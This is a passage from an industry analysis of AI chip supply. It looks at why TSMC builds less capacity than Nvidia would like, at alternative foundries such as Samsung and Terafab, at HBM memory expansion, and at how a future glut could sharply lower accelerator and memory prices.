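The same investment would be worth far more to Nvidia than to TSMC. Assuming about six Rubins per wafer, a price of $55,000 each and the earlier estimate of parts costs, Nvidia earns roughly $250,000 per wafer above manufacturing cost. If memory and packaging were available, paying $8,000 to have capacity ready for one more wafer would be worthwhile for Nvidia even if the chance of needing it were only 4%. Nvidia's gain per wafer would shrink as accelerators became plentiful, but it is so much larger than TSMC's that TSMC could act sensibly for its shareholders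 and still build far less capacity than its customers would like.

Customers could narrow this gap by sharing the risk, for example by promising to pay for wafers whether or not they need them. Nvidia takes on some of that risk through its $390 billion of purchase commitments, which also cover other suppliers.

The table shows TSMC's capital spending rising by about half in 2026, but revenue is growing almost as fast, so the company is investing much the same share of its revenue as in 2024. According to AlphaSense, TSMC says revenue should grow faster than capital spending if the company does its job properly. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its budget the same in October despite higher expected sales. This is weak evidence that TSMC is too cautious, because tools were scarce and it couldn't have installed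 more machines by December even with a larger budget.

TSMC's management doesn't deny the problem. At the company's annual meeting in June, Wei said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Buyers of computing would clearly have been better off if TSMC had built more capacity in 2024, but it is less clear that TSMC would have been, given what it knew then.

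### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung's best-known order is the $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla, which runs until the end of 2033. The earlier upper limit of 825,000 wafers, spread over eight years, is about 8,600 a month, or 5% of the N3 capacity that TSMC should have at the end of 2026. Samsung could make many more wafers if other designers followed Tesla, and it has memory profits to invest. But if changing foundries takes five years, as Wei estimates, a designer who starts now might not get large volumes until about 2031. Wei has an interest in making the switch sound difficult, and designers already working with Samsung could move sooner.

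Intel's most definite contribution is the packaging that Google has booked for 2028, which adds no wafers.

Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, have started a chip-making project called Terafab. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that Wei would require TSMC to run the factory. TSMC was also considering Texas for its own factories. If the companies reached an agreement in early 2027 and construction took the usual two to three years, Terafab would start production in 2029 or 2030.

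All of these factories would need EUV machines from ASML. If Samsung or Terafab gets a machine that TSMC would otherwise have installed, total EUV capacity stays the same, although designers gain another supplier. On the July call, Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan asked whether rivals might take more of ASML's additional output in 2028. Wei answered that who won would depend on technology, manufacturing and customer trust, but didn't say how many machines TSMC had reserved.

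### More memory

Memory makers are expanding on a similar timescale. In November 2025 Samsung announced that a new production line at Pyeongtaek in South Korea would start operating in 2028. A month later Micron said it expected its new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027.

Memory makers can also use new DRAM lines for ordinary memory and will favour HBM only if accelerator designers pay enough, so these dates don't show how much HBM will be available. New factories could therefore help phone and PC makers before they help Nvidia. The newest DRAM processes also use EUV, so memory makers are competing with TSMC for ASML's machines.

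A sharp fall in demand for consumer electronics could free existing lines for HBM sooner, but manufacturers would still have to stack and test the extra memory and get accelerator designers to approve it.

### The glut after the pandemic

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 ended in a glut. During the pandemic, people bought more PCs and other electronics, and manufacturers placed extra orders to protect themselves. TSMC published a three-year spending plan in 2021. It planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022 but cut that to $36.3 billion as demand for phones and PCs weakened. By 2023, its N5 lines were partly empty.

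Memory prices fell much further than wafer prices. TSMC gave Nvidia only slightly better terms in 2023, while Micron's revenue fell by half in a year, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, mainly because memory prices collapsed. If accelerators became plentiful, memory prices would probably fall furthest again, and TSMC would try to keep its wafer prices steady.

The earlier demand curve shows why prices can fall so far. Suppose capacity doubles from 50 to 100 wafers just as every buyer becomes willing to pay $30,000 less. The table gives the resulting prices in thousands of dollars.

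| | Many competing sellers | One seller |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wafers, original demand | 125 | 125 |
| 50 wafers, weaker demand | 95 | 95 |
| 100 wafers, original demand | 50 | 105 |
| 100 wafers, weaker demand | 20 | 90 |

If sellers compete, the two changes together lower the price by 84%. A sole seller would leave some of the wafers unused and lower its price by only 28%. New factories will therefore lower prices more if TPUs and AMD's accelerators have become good substitutes for Nvidia's GPUs by the time the factories open.

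Demand for PCs fell in 2022 after millions of households had bought them earlier than they otherwise would have and didn't need new ones for several years. AI companies, by contrast, tend to want more computing as it gets cheaper and their models become more useful, which would soften a fall in prices. But a few cloud companies and AI developers buy most accelerators, and several of them depend on investors and lenders. If two or three ran short of money at once, demand could drop faster than it did for PCs.

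Long-term commitments could make such a drop worse for the companies selling computing. Nvidia has promised to buy components for years ahead, so accelerators might keep arriving after demand had weakened. Contracts would protect TSMC and the memory makers for a while, but cloud companies would have to lower their rents to find customers for the new machines. Those machines would also compete with the millions of older accelerators already in use.

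The falling rents of November 2026 have not yet changed TSMC's public position. On 23 November Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, told a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called that short-term fluctuations would not change the industry's growth. DIGITIMES' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short. That shortage is weak evidence that demand is holding up, because customers order wafers many months before they use the chips. A fall in demand would show up first in rents, then in accelerator orders, and later in TSMC's factories.

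### Capacity in the long run

For the next year or so, capacity is almost fixed. TSMC can convert some lines and run others harder, but even a large price rise would produce few extra wafers. Prices therefore rise or fall sharply when demand changes.

Capacity in 2029 will depend heavily on what suppliers and customers expect today. If they expect accelerators to stay scarce and expensive, TSMC will build more factories, designers will sign longer commitments, and Samsung will find it easier to win orders. The extra supply should then push prices down towards the cost of making accelerators in new factories, including a normal return on investment, plus any premium buyers will still pay for better design and software. If rents fall in 2027 and TSMC slows its work in Arizona, buyers could face another shortage a few years later.
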